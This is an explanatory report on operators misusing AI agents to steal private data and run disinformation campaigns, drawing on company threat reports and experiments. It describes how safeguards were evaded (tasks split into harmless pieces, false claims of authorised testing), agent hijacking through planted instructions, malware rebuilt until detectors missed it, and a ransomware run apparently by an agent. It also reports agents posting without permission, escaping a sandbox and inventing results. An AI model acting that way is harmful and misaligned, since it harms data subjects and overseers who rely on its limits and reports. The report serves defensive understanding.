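# Misuse of AI agents to obtain private data and spread disinformation at scale

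## What counts as misuse of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a social media account. The person or group directing an agent is its operator, and misuse is an operator's deliberate use of the agent for a harmful purpose. There are now documented cases of operators using agents to obtain private data and to spread disinformation.

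*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 a French-speaking operator used Claude, a model family from the US company Anthropic, to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The operator's agents copied about 140,000 records, including users' political opinions, from a single campaign-management platform.

Anthropic also traced about 70 invented news websites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for the sites. Anthropic counted 8,913 articles across the sites, in roughly 20 languages, and there may have been more. Real readers showed little visible interest in most of them.

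### How an agent works

Simon Willison, a software developer, says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), defines agents more loosely as any AI system that uses language models to fulfil an objective. An ordinary chatbot could fit that description, so the definition needs to include both the tools and the loop.

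The operator starts the loop by stating a goal in ordinary language. The model splits the goal into smaller tasks and chooses a first action, which it writes as a request to use a tool, such as opening a page, running code or sending a message. The scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result, adjusts its plan and chooses the next action. This repeats until the model treats the goal as complete or the scaffold ends the run. A lead agent can also start other agents, called subagents, that each take on part of the task, often in parallel.

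A 2026 data breach in Spain is a real example of this loop. AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* describes how an attacker's agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in successfully. The agent then searched the application for more flaws on its own, and those it found let it open invoices and alter personal data. This was the first breach by an attacker's agent reported to the agency. The agency warned that the facts come from the affected organisation and still need analysis, and that one notification does not establish a trend.

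A basic chatbot has no such loop. It takes in text and produces text. Aalto University's teaching material *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* gives the example of the time of day, which a chatbot can only guess but an agent can look up.

The contrast with older automated tools is less obvious, because a scripted bot also acts, but its author has fixed in advance what it can do. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) compares agents with the conventional programs that security testers use to probe systems. Testers can list everything a conventional program may do, its settings limit what it can affect, and only people with some training can use it. Happe and colleagues concede that older tools had loosened each of these limits separately, but agents loosen all three at once. Their argument concerns hacking tools, but it applies fairly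 well to social media, where a scripted bot posts what its author wrote, while an agent can read a stranger's reply and answer it.

Some real operations are hard to classify as agent or chatbot use. Anthropic found that some operators asked Claude for help as they would ask an engineering colleague, others had it run commands while they chose each target themselves, and others left groups of agents to work for hours or days. The LKM news network is a borderline case because its prompts required a fixed output format and fixed article lengths, which resembles a script with a language model filling one slot. More autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions Anthropic describes.

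### Misuse, accident and hijacking

An agent can expose private data by accident, without a malicious operator, as happened in an incident that Meta confirmed in March 2026. An engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, acting on that answer opened a large amount of company data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports that the exposed data included user data.

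An accidental intrusion by an AI agent may leave the victim with the same traces as a deliberate one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to tell from the traffic that it came from OpenAI. The source became clear only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

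In agent hijacking, the wrongdoer is someone other than the agent's operator. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term for attacks in which an outsider places malicious instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a website or a code repository. The agent may then send its user's sensitive data to the attacker. Chocron and colleagues classify harm by the operator's intent, so they group hijacking with misconfiguration as "unintentional harm". This works for their purpose of tracing agents to accounts, since an innocent operator will not try to hide. It is less useful for prevention, because fixing a careless setting does not stop an attacker who keeps planting instructions.

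One operation can involve both hijacking and misuse. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, used them to obtain the vendor's access keys, and ran further attacks with the stolen keys. The operator behind the theft of political records also used stolen keys. Chocron and colleagues define the operator as the party that builds the agent and holds the account with the model's vendor, but someone using stolen keys doesn't hold the account. "Operator" here therefore means whoever directs the agent, regardless of who pays for the account.

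These distinctions affect which safeguards can work. Companies often have a person approve an agent's actions before it takes them. Happe and colleagues point out that this protects well-meaning operators from unintended harm but does not stop malicious ones, who can approve the attack themselves.

### Stealing, assembling and inferring private data

The most obvious way to obtain private data is theft, in which the operator breaks into a system and copies data out (exfiltration). Criminals Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records.

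Assembly, or profiling, means collecting public facts about a person and joining them into one record, which requires no break-in. An operator linked to Iran used Claude to build an automated system that added information from open sources to an existing list of targets, covering hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Profiling can harm people even when every fact in the record is already public. A home town, an employer and a photograph of a front door do little harm on three separate websites, but a stranger who has all three knows where to find the person.

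Inference can produce information that a person never published. The operator of a commercial surveillance platform, which Anthropic cut off in June 2026, gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and had it return each author's likely location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. Re-identification, which links a pseudonymous account or record to a real person, often works by inference too. Inferences can be wrong, and someone wrongly labelled an "opponent of the government" may be harmed as badly as someone labelled correctly.

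Operators combine these methods. The French-speaking hacktivist merged stolen files with older leaked databases to build a service where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. The distinction still matters because the defences differ. Better passwords and faster software updates can stop a theft, but they don't protect information already on public pages.

### Misinformation, disinformation and influence operations

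*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information "regardless of intent". Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. An article can therefore be disinformation when its author publishes it but only misinformation when a reader who believes it passes it on.

Outsiders usually have to infer intent from behaviour, but an operator's requests to a model sometimes make it clear. When Claude marked claims as unverified, an operator tied to Russian state media told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Another operator, in Bangladesh, wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

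An influence operation can consist entirely of true statements. Anthropic defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate public discourse with intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence people, typically while concealing who started, paid for or coordinated them. A hundred accounts posing as ordinary citizens could meet this definition while posting only accurate statistics, because they deceive people about who is speaking, which fact-checking the posts would not reveal. Platforms use the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for accounts that act together while pretending to be independent people.

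### Hard cases

A marketer in Kenya used Claude to produce political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous public comment. Some praised a cabinet minister over electricity prices and others attacked the opposition. The same person used the same workflow and template for retail brands, so neither the tool nor the technique distinguishes the political work from the retail work. The political work is an influence operation under Anthropic's definition because it hid a coordinated campaign behind invented citizens, even though the posts apparently reached no real audience. The retail work deceives customers in the same way and is also misuse, but it only marginally fits a definition built around public discourse because its subject is shopping. If the minister's office had published all 50 posts under its own name, there would have been no influence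 operation, no matter how much of the text Claude wrote.

In the next case, an engineer, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a telephone interception system for Mali's state intelligence service. Two facts count against calling this misuse: many states intercept calls lawfully, and Claude wrote the software but did not listen to anyone. It still looks like misuse because the definition depends on the operator's purpose, and building the system served that purpose as directly as running it would have. The engineer also had the system designed to get around a legal requirement for court orders. If it had complied with that requirement, the case would be much closer. Anthropic's rules prohibit surveillance without consent, but they are not law, and people who accept lawful interception could reasonably disagree with them.

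At the other end, a citizen asks an agent to draft a letter to an official, signs it and mentions the help. Leaving out the mention would change little, because the writer exists, lives where the letter says and holds the opinion in it. One operator who sends 500 letters from 500 invented residents, however, deceives the official. An advocacy group falls in between if its agent writes individual letters for real members, each of whom approves the text with a click. The definitions above count that as legitimate as long as the members are real and have agreed. But an official who takes the letters for 500 separate efforts will overestimate how strongly people feel, and the definitions don't address that problem.

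### Where the evidence comes from

Most knowledge of real operations comes from AI companies' threat reports. These companies can read an operator's requests while the operation is still being built, often before any platform or victim has noticed it. In its report, Anthropic covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and cautions that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The cases show what operators have managed to do, but not how often it happens.

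Anthropic also sees only the use of its own models, and it cannot follow a campaign once it goes live. Some of the striking figures come from operators' own dashboards, and Anthropic could not verify them. It has an interest in looking vigilant, though it admits failures, including one case in which Claude complied across many sessions without intervention. Such records also miss operators who run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers other companies' tools as well as Google's Gemini, but its cases are still a selected sample. Happe and colleagues reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that operators mostly speed up familiar work and rarely attempt novel attacks. They also found few neutral statistics on model use, so there is no reliable total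 to compare with a count of banned accounts.

Chocron and colleagues observe that a model's vendor sees requests and accounts but not what the agent does in the outside world, while the victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them. A breach notification like the Spanish one is therefore useful for learning what an agent did, but not which account was behind it.

Controlled experiments avoid much of this, because the researchers set the task and know the right answer. They can measure precision, the share of an agent's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of all true matches that it finds. They can also have people attempt a task with and without AI, which is the cleanest way to estimate uplift, meaning how much more harm an operator can do with AI than without it. But these experiments are artificial. They may have no defenders or moderators, and their designers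 choose what counts as success. The success rates of up to 84.62% reported for XBOW, a commercial agent for security testing, were on XBOW's own benchmarks. Results also go out of date quickly. Happe and colleagues cite a research prototype called cochise whose success rate rose 16- to 25-fold with the models that appeared around November 2025, so an experiment that found agents harmless in early 2025 is weak evidence about agents now. For research on defenses, Wei and colleagues want evaluations to cover risk across the whole information system and take budgets into account, not only measure detectors' accuracy on fixed collections of text.

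Measurements on platforms come closest to showing a disinformation campaign's effect on the public. Researchers can count accounts, posts, shares and replies, and follow a story from one site to another. But they usually start after the material is in circulation, and they rarely know which model wrote it, if any did. They also depend on operators inadvertently revealing the campaign. The LKM network's operators did so on 11 September 2025, when its supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Engagement figures need particular care because operators fake them. A platform built to manipulate Malaysian politics had a setting for the number of artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

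## Why agents make these abuses cheaper and larger

People stole data, compiled dossiers and planted false stories long before AI agents existed, but the cost of human labour limited how much they could do. Agents now do much of that work. How much difference this makes depends on what an operator can gain from each target.

### When a target is worth attacking

An operator who wants money should attack a target only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the value of a success and c the cost of one attempt. The attempt is worthwhile when

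p × V > c

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) bases its account of internet crime on this condition. In this account, an attacker's costs include finding suitable victims and turning access into money, as well as breaking in.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one attempt in 200 succeeds and that each success is worth $1,000. Each attempt then brings in $5 on average. If an attempt costs $20 in human labour, the operator loses $15 per target. If it costs $3 in agent time, the operator gains $2. Over 10,000 targets, either method produces about 50 victims and $50,000, but the human labour costs $200,000 and the agents cost $30,000.

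Before AI agents, the cost of working on each victim individually protected most people from targeted attacks. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which will sometimes unlock its owner's bank account. Learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts they unlocked would yield. Criminals therefore sent identical emails to millions of people or studied a few rich targets closely. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calls these strategies breadth and depth, and argues that language models will let attackers combine them.

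The $20 and $3 in the example are close to real prices. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) measured the cost of ARTEMIS, a scaffold for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). The cheaper of two configurations cost $18.21 an hour. An average American penetration tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. At those rates, $20 buys 20 minutes of the tester's time and $3 buys about ten minutes of the agent's. The other configuration cost $59 an hour and found a similar number of flaws, so the saving depends heavily on how the operator sets up the agent.

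Prices also differ between models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models on a simulated corporate attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices per run, not per successful attack, and the cheapest model got the least far. Some operators pay nothing. Anthropic found that the French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other customers' stolen access keys.

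The cheaper an attack is to attempt, the larger the share of attempts defenders have to block. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) shows that attacks become unprofitable once the chance of blocking them exceeds 1 − c/V, where c is the cost of an attempt and V is the attacker's gain if it succeeds. If a success is worth $1,000, a defender has to block more than 98% of $20 attempts to make them unprofitable, but more than 99.7% of $3 attempts.

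Carlini and colleagues argue that an agent's mistakes matter little to a criminal. If 10% of attempts fail because the model wrongly identified a flaw, the operator loses only 10% of the value. That is true when margins are wide, but in the example, the operator would lose money again if mistakes cut the success rate by more than 40%.

The other two terms can change as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test on real software and hardware, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%, and neither model solved any in the top "elite" group. V may rise if a model can find the most valuable material in stolen files. Carlini and colleagues tried this on half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A language model found more than 600 passwords with over 95% precision, while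 a conventional scanner found slightly more than 300 with just under 70%. The model cost $60 to $100 to run and the scanner $1.50, so the extra passwords were worth finding only if each would earn more than about 40 cents.

Turning access into money is still hard. Herley points out that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules" to pass the money on before the bank notices, and an agent that steals more passwords does not recruit more mules. But this obstacle protects bank accounts better than privacy. A hacktivist who wants to expose a party's members has succeeded once the list is public. A firm that sells influence operations earns its fee from the client, whether or not anyone believes the articles. For such operators, V is what the result is worth to them or their client, and a lower c can be enough for a campaign to go ahead.

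### What each feature saves

Agents that can use tools save people the work of carrying out a model's suggestions by hand. A person using a chatbot has to copy each command into the target system, run it, bring back the result, and understand enough to notice when something has gone wrong. Anthropic describes criminals who gave an agent a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and let it examine each system and write its own scripts. They often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. Agents save the most work when every target is different, because attackers used to have to study each unfamiliar system.

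The longer an agent can work without correction, the less of a person's time it takes to supervise. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it.

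AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network without human help on all 12 attempts, although the network had no deliberately planted way in. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A criminal using the public version against a guarded company would therefore face more obstacles.

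Parallel subagents save time more than money. When ARTEMIS finds something promising in a scan, it starts a subagent to investigate while the main agent carries on, and these subagents were its largest expense. Ten subagents on ten targets use roughly as much model time as one agent working through the targets in turn. But they finish sooner, which matters because stolen passwords and unpatched flaws do not stay usable for long. Subagents also free the operator from keeping track of ten jobs. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose lead agent routinely divided the work of exploring networks among many subagents.

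With memory files, operators don't have to brief an agent again at every session. The same group saved its target lists, stolen credentials, progress and standing instructions so that a new session could resume mid-campaign. An influence operator whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates kept one file of political doctrine that gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions. In another influence operation, aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group, several people shared an agent platform whose memory held banned words and approved sources. A newcomer to such an operation could produce material in the house style without being trained or knowing the other people involved.

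Agents cut costs partly by supplying skills that are hard to hire. An operator aligned with the Chinese government spoke no Arabic but used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and to translate their replies as they arrived. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once employed many teams of analysts but is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Coding is the skill that agents most often supply. The engineer who built Mali's interception platform worked mostly alone, using Claude in place of a programming staff.

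Models replace some skills better than others. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited technical ability who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attackers needed only weak passwords and login pages open to the internet to get in. The models supplied plans and scripts that would normally suggest a well-funded development team. But when a plan failed, the attackers could not work out why or invent another approach, so they moved on to easier targets.

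Operators can also divide a harmful job into parts that look harmless. A criminal who hires programmers and translators risks that one of them will understand the project and refuse, ask for more money or call the police. An agent working on one part may have no way to recognise the whole. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building malware and fake login pages, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the operator broke the project into ordinary web-development tasks. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that checks on single requests can miss harm that results from a series of individually harmless actions. The operator still has to plan the pieces and put them back together.

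### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic judges uplift, the extra harm an operator can do with AI, by speed (how quickly the operator gets results), scale (how many targets the operator can handle) and depth (how far the operator gets with each target). As an example of speed, criminals in one intrusion went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

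An operation can gain a lot on one measure and very little on another. The attackers in the AWS case gained a lot of scale, but AWS rates what they did after getting in as "shallow". The hacktivist gained on all three measures, reaching the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 tracked targets and building a search engine for the stolen records.

Estimates of uplift are partly guesswork, because nobody can watch the same operator run the same campaign without AI. Anthropic usually infers what would have happened from the number of people such work used to need. That is reasonable for the hacktivist, whose output was plainly too much for one person. It is less convincing for an experienced state agency, which could have hired the people anyway. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues likewise expected models to help ordinary criminal groups much more than governments.

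AI agents can help attackers without introducing new kinds of attack. In Anthropic's report, attackers usually got in through stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails. Happe and colleagues argue that even small technical improvements become alarming when they make attacks cheaper, because attackers can then overwhelm defenders whose resources have not grown.

### A year of banned accounts

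Case reports describe the most striking operators. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, kept only those with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 are neither all the banned accounts nor a random sample of them.

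For each account, they summarised the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. This gave 13,873 observations. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 broad tactics, from early reconnaissance to final damage, and together the accounts used AI for all 14.

Most operators used AI to prepare attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that 560 of the 832 operators (67.3%) used it to write malware. While 55.9% used AI to collect data from compromised machines, only 54 operators (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or going from one machine to another inside a network they had already entered.

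The least skilled operators used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years earlier, using 16 might have indicated a well-resourced and experienced group. The narrow gap between the two groups is consistent with models substituting for skill, but the study has no comparison group from before AI, and it counts a technique whether or not the operator used it well. The attackers in the AWS case also tried many techniques, but mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest.

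Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat the operator poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. Because these factors are added, working malware with no known victim still counts, whereas the many risk formulas that multiply such factors give zero if any one is zero. The score measures how much an account should worry defenders, so a high score does not mean that an attack succeeded.

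The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found a change in operators' requests that better detection explains less easily. Searching for user accounts inside a compromised system became 8.9% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%. This is fair evidence that the operators Anthropic catches are using AI at later stages of their attacks. It does not show that 56% of malicious users everywhere are dangerous, and it covers only hacking, not disinformation.

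### Whether more autonomy means more harm

The operators described in Anthropic's report used Claude in ways that ranged from conversational help to attacks by groups of agents working on their own for days. In the most automated attacks, scheduled jobs renewed stolen login tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

The evidence that this range is also a scale of danger is mixed. Guru and colleagues argue that the lasting difference between high-risk and low-risk operators will be the scaffolding that lets a model link the stages of an attack by itself. Their main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. It received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. But in their data, people who misused the chat interface had about the same risk scores as people who misused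 Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic coding tool, which suggests that access to an agent is not enough to make someone dangerous.

Anthropic's later report treats autonomy and harm as separate, because people directed every stage of several of the worst intrusions it describes. A Russian espionage group whose members chose each target took more than 300,000 national identity records from a single North African agency. In a fully scheduled operation, 13 agents collected mostly public material, including US military documents and government contract notices. The difference in harm came from whom the operators attacked and what data those victims held.

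Disinformation shows the same pattern. A largely automated operation in Bangladesh produced at least 300 false stories, but Anthropic found no evidence that they spread beyond the accounts that posted them. State media outlets, where human editors used Claude in their newsroom work, reached the largest genuine audiences.

Still, autonomy can increase the total harm without making any single attack worse. Anthropic says autonomy lowers an operator's costs while leaving the possible payoff "largely unchanged". In the earlier example, the $1,000 victim loses no more to an agent than to a person, but the operator now has a reason to attack thousands of people who weren't worth the trouble before. Carlini and colleagues would dispute that payoffs stay the same, since they expect models to extract more from each victim too.

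In the operations Anthropic describes, people were still heavily involved in the work that mattered most to them: choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. Their attention therefore limits how far an operation can grow, though operators have begun to delegate some of the reviewing. The Chinese-speaking group, for example, had its collected documents summarised and scored automatically before anyone read them.

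## Breaking into systems and stealing data

An attacker who breaks into systems to steal data finds targets, gains access to a machine or an account, spreads to other systems, collects the valuable data and copies it out. Criminals then extort the victim or sell the data, while spies keep it.

Two operations from 2025 show how people and agents have divided this work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that abused the company's models to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions,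 chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002, links it to the Chinese state and confirmed that the group broke into a handful of its targets.

### Who did what at each stage

The extortionist used Claude Code to scan thousands of remote-access points across the internet and sort the results by country and technology, then chose victims from the organisations that turned out to be vulnerable. GTG-1002's members instead told their agents which organisations to target. The agents then mapped each organisation's systems without further guidance, keeping separate records so that they could work on several at once.

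GTG-1002's members supervised the break-ins more closely. An agent looked for a weakness, wrote an attack and tested whether it would work, then waited for a person to approve its use. In Anthropic's example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. The extortionist used Claude Code for help during live break-ins and had it rewrite malicious programs so that security software would not recognise them. Both the group and the extortionist falsely told the model that their attacks were authorised security tests.

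To spread through a network, the agents took the passwords they had collected, tried them on other systems and recorded what each one opened. GTG-1002's members authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided whether to enter especially sensitive systems, but left the rest to the agents. Few of the operators in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts used AI at this stage.

GTG-1002's agents worked with the least supervision when collecting data. A stolen database can hold far more than a thief wants, and people used to have to read through it. The agents searched one technology company's databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. In the extortion campaign, Claude Code extracted Social Security numbers, bank details and patient records.

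GTG-1002's members made the final decision about which data to copy out and keep. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, an agent worked for two to six hours, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing its summary and approving the selection. The extortionist, by contrast, let Claude Code choose which data to take.

The extortionist threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them as most ransomware gangs do. Anthropic found that Claude Code analysed each victim's finances to set a ransom and wrote a note quoting the victim's financial figures and number of employees. It also drafted "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing the individuals in it. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Anthropic does not mention any payments. GTG-1002 demanded no ransom, and apparently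 passed its access on to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

### How autonomous GTG-1002 was

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of GTG-1002's tactical work by itself, based mainly on the speed of the requests. At the busiest times, the system made thousands of requests, at several per second, faster than anyone could type. The agents also took in much more text than they wrote, which suggests they were analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader.

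Outsiders can do little to check this estimate. Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces that other investigators could look for, and did not explain how it counted units of work. In the two examples that include times, the person's share of the total time is about 1% to 14%, depending on which ends of the ranges are combined. People also had to build the system and choose the targets, so an overall human share of 10% to 20% is plausible. But the times also come from Anthropic, so this comparison shows only that its figures are consistent with each other.

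The 80% to 90% estimate is also a poor guide to who controlled the campaign. An agent could spend four hours preparing an attack, but a person still decided whether to launch it. The agents let one person oversee more attacks. Someone who needs ten minutes for each four-hour run could in principle keep 24 runs going at once.

Claude's mistakes made it less useful to the operators. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as critical discoveries. Anthropic says that the operators therefore had to validate every result carefully, and it considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But the operators' approvals took only two to ten minutes, which is too short to check hours of technical work. Either they did more checking at other times, or they approved some attacks that could not have worked.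 The latter would help explain why the attacks succeeded against so few of the roughly 30 targets, though Anthropic doesn't give a reason.

### Four intrusion campaigns from 2026

According to Anthropic, every class of attacker it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's methods by September 2026. Anyone can now download free software that provides much of the same scaffold. In most of the 2026 intrusions, agents carried out or coordinated the attacks themselves.

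GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation whose behaviour matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. Security companies normally update their products to recognise new malware, which forces attackers to replace it. GTG-20006 used agents to monitor whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer caught it. The human members mainly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions.

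The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. It took 300,000 identity records from a North African agency, as well as registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic says attackers who automate this rebuilding can "at least in theory" get past detections faster than defenders can create them. It gives no figures for how long a rebuild took or how often the new version reached a victim undetected, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

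GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several criminals it suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys developers had left there by mistake. A second system supplied stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where developers store code. Credentials from these two sources got this person into most of the systems they are confirmed to have breached. Searching so many apps mostly requires conventional software, but agents helped the group navigate the systems it entered.

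The group also reached victims through their suppliers. One affiliate broke into a company that provides software to other businesses and used its systems to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate obtained more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from over 40 corporate tenants (companies' separate areas within a shared cloud service) in about 34 hours. A sign-in token shows that a user has already logged in, so whoever holds it can often get in without the password. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of this work, which suggests the theft needed little human labour. The figures are weaker evidence of how much private information was exposed, because the tokens came from a store of login sessions and many probably arrived together. Anthropic does not say how many still worked or what data they opened.

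Anthropic's other figures for the group call for the same caution. At an airline, the criminals reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but this does not prove that they copied the records. Anthropic reports only as the criminals' claim that they could control the chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. The harm to individuals is clearer in the case of one affiliate's online shop, which sold stolen payment-card records with the cardholders' personal details and an interactive map of their addresses.

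GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group whose lead agent divided work among subagents, targeted roughly 50 organisations. Its agents searched security software and network equipment around the clock for zero-days, which are flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. They proposed a possible flaw, wrote code to exploit it, tested the code on a copy of the product and revised it until it worked. One such process produced more than a dozen of what Anthropic calls "possible" zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory.

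The group took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education company, and the names, phone numbers and home addresses of citizens from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its members usually stepped in themselves only after an agent or a weak password had given them access. They did this hands-on work only against victims in China, although their automated systems targeted organisations around the world.

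CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the search for flaws to two Chinese undergraduates, but Anthropic describes a team of several operators, two of whom were students. One student had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The case shows trained people doing much more than their numbers would suggest, but it is weak evidence that a complete beginner could do the same.

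GTG-50020 is the Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's testing system to obtain its access keys. The criminal had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, taking about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and seeking $1.5 million to $2.5 million by ransoming or selling it. After the attack on the AI vendor succeeded, the criminal used the same approach, with small changes, on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed.

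The criminal kept a file for each target with instructions on what the agents should attack. Agents working in parallel then looked for weaknesses and tried to exploit them, and the system retested their findings before adding them to a report. Retesting deals with the problem GTG-1002 had with invented results, because the system can check a password by trying to log in with it. Judging whether a stolen document is important is much harder to automate.

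### What "entirely" means in the JadePuffer case

Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer, a case from July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The original account is Clark's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), written for the cloud security company Sysdig.

The agent entered through a known flaw in an internet-facing server that ran Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords and access keys, and copied user records and stored credentials from its database. It then attacked its real target, a separate company server with a production database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom demand, and then deleted whole databases.

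Clark had several reasons to conclude that a language model was in control. The attack code contained comments explaining why the agent had chosen each step, which people rarely write in code they intend to use once. When the agent created an administrator account and could not log in to it, it found the cause, deleted the account and made a working one within 31 seconds of the failure. It also acted on ordinary written text that someone had planted on the target, which a simple scanning program would have ignored. Across the operation, it issued more than 600 distinct, purposeful pieces of code.

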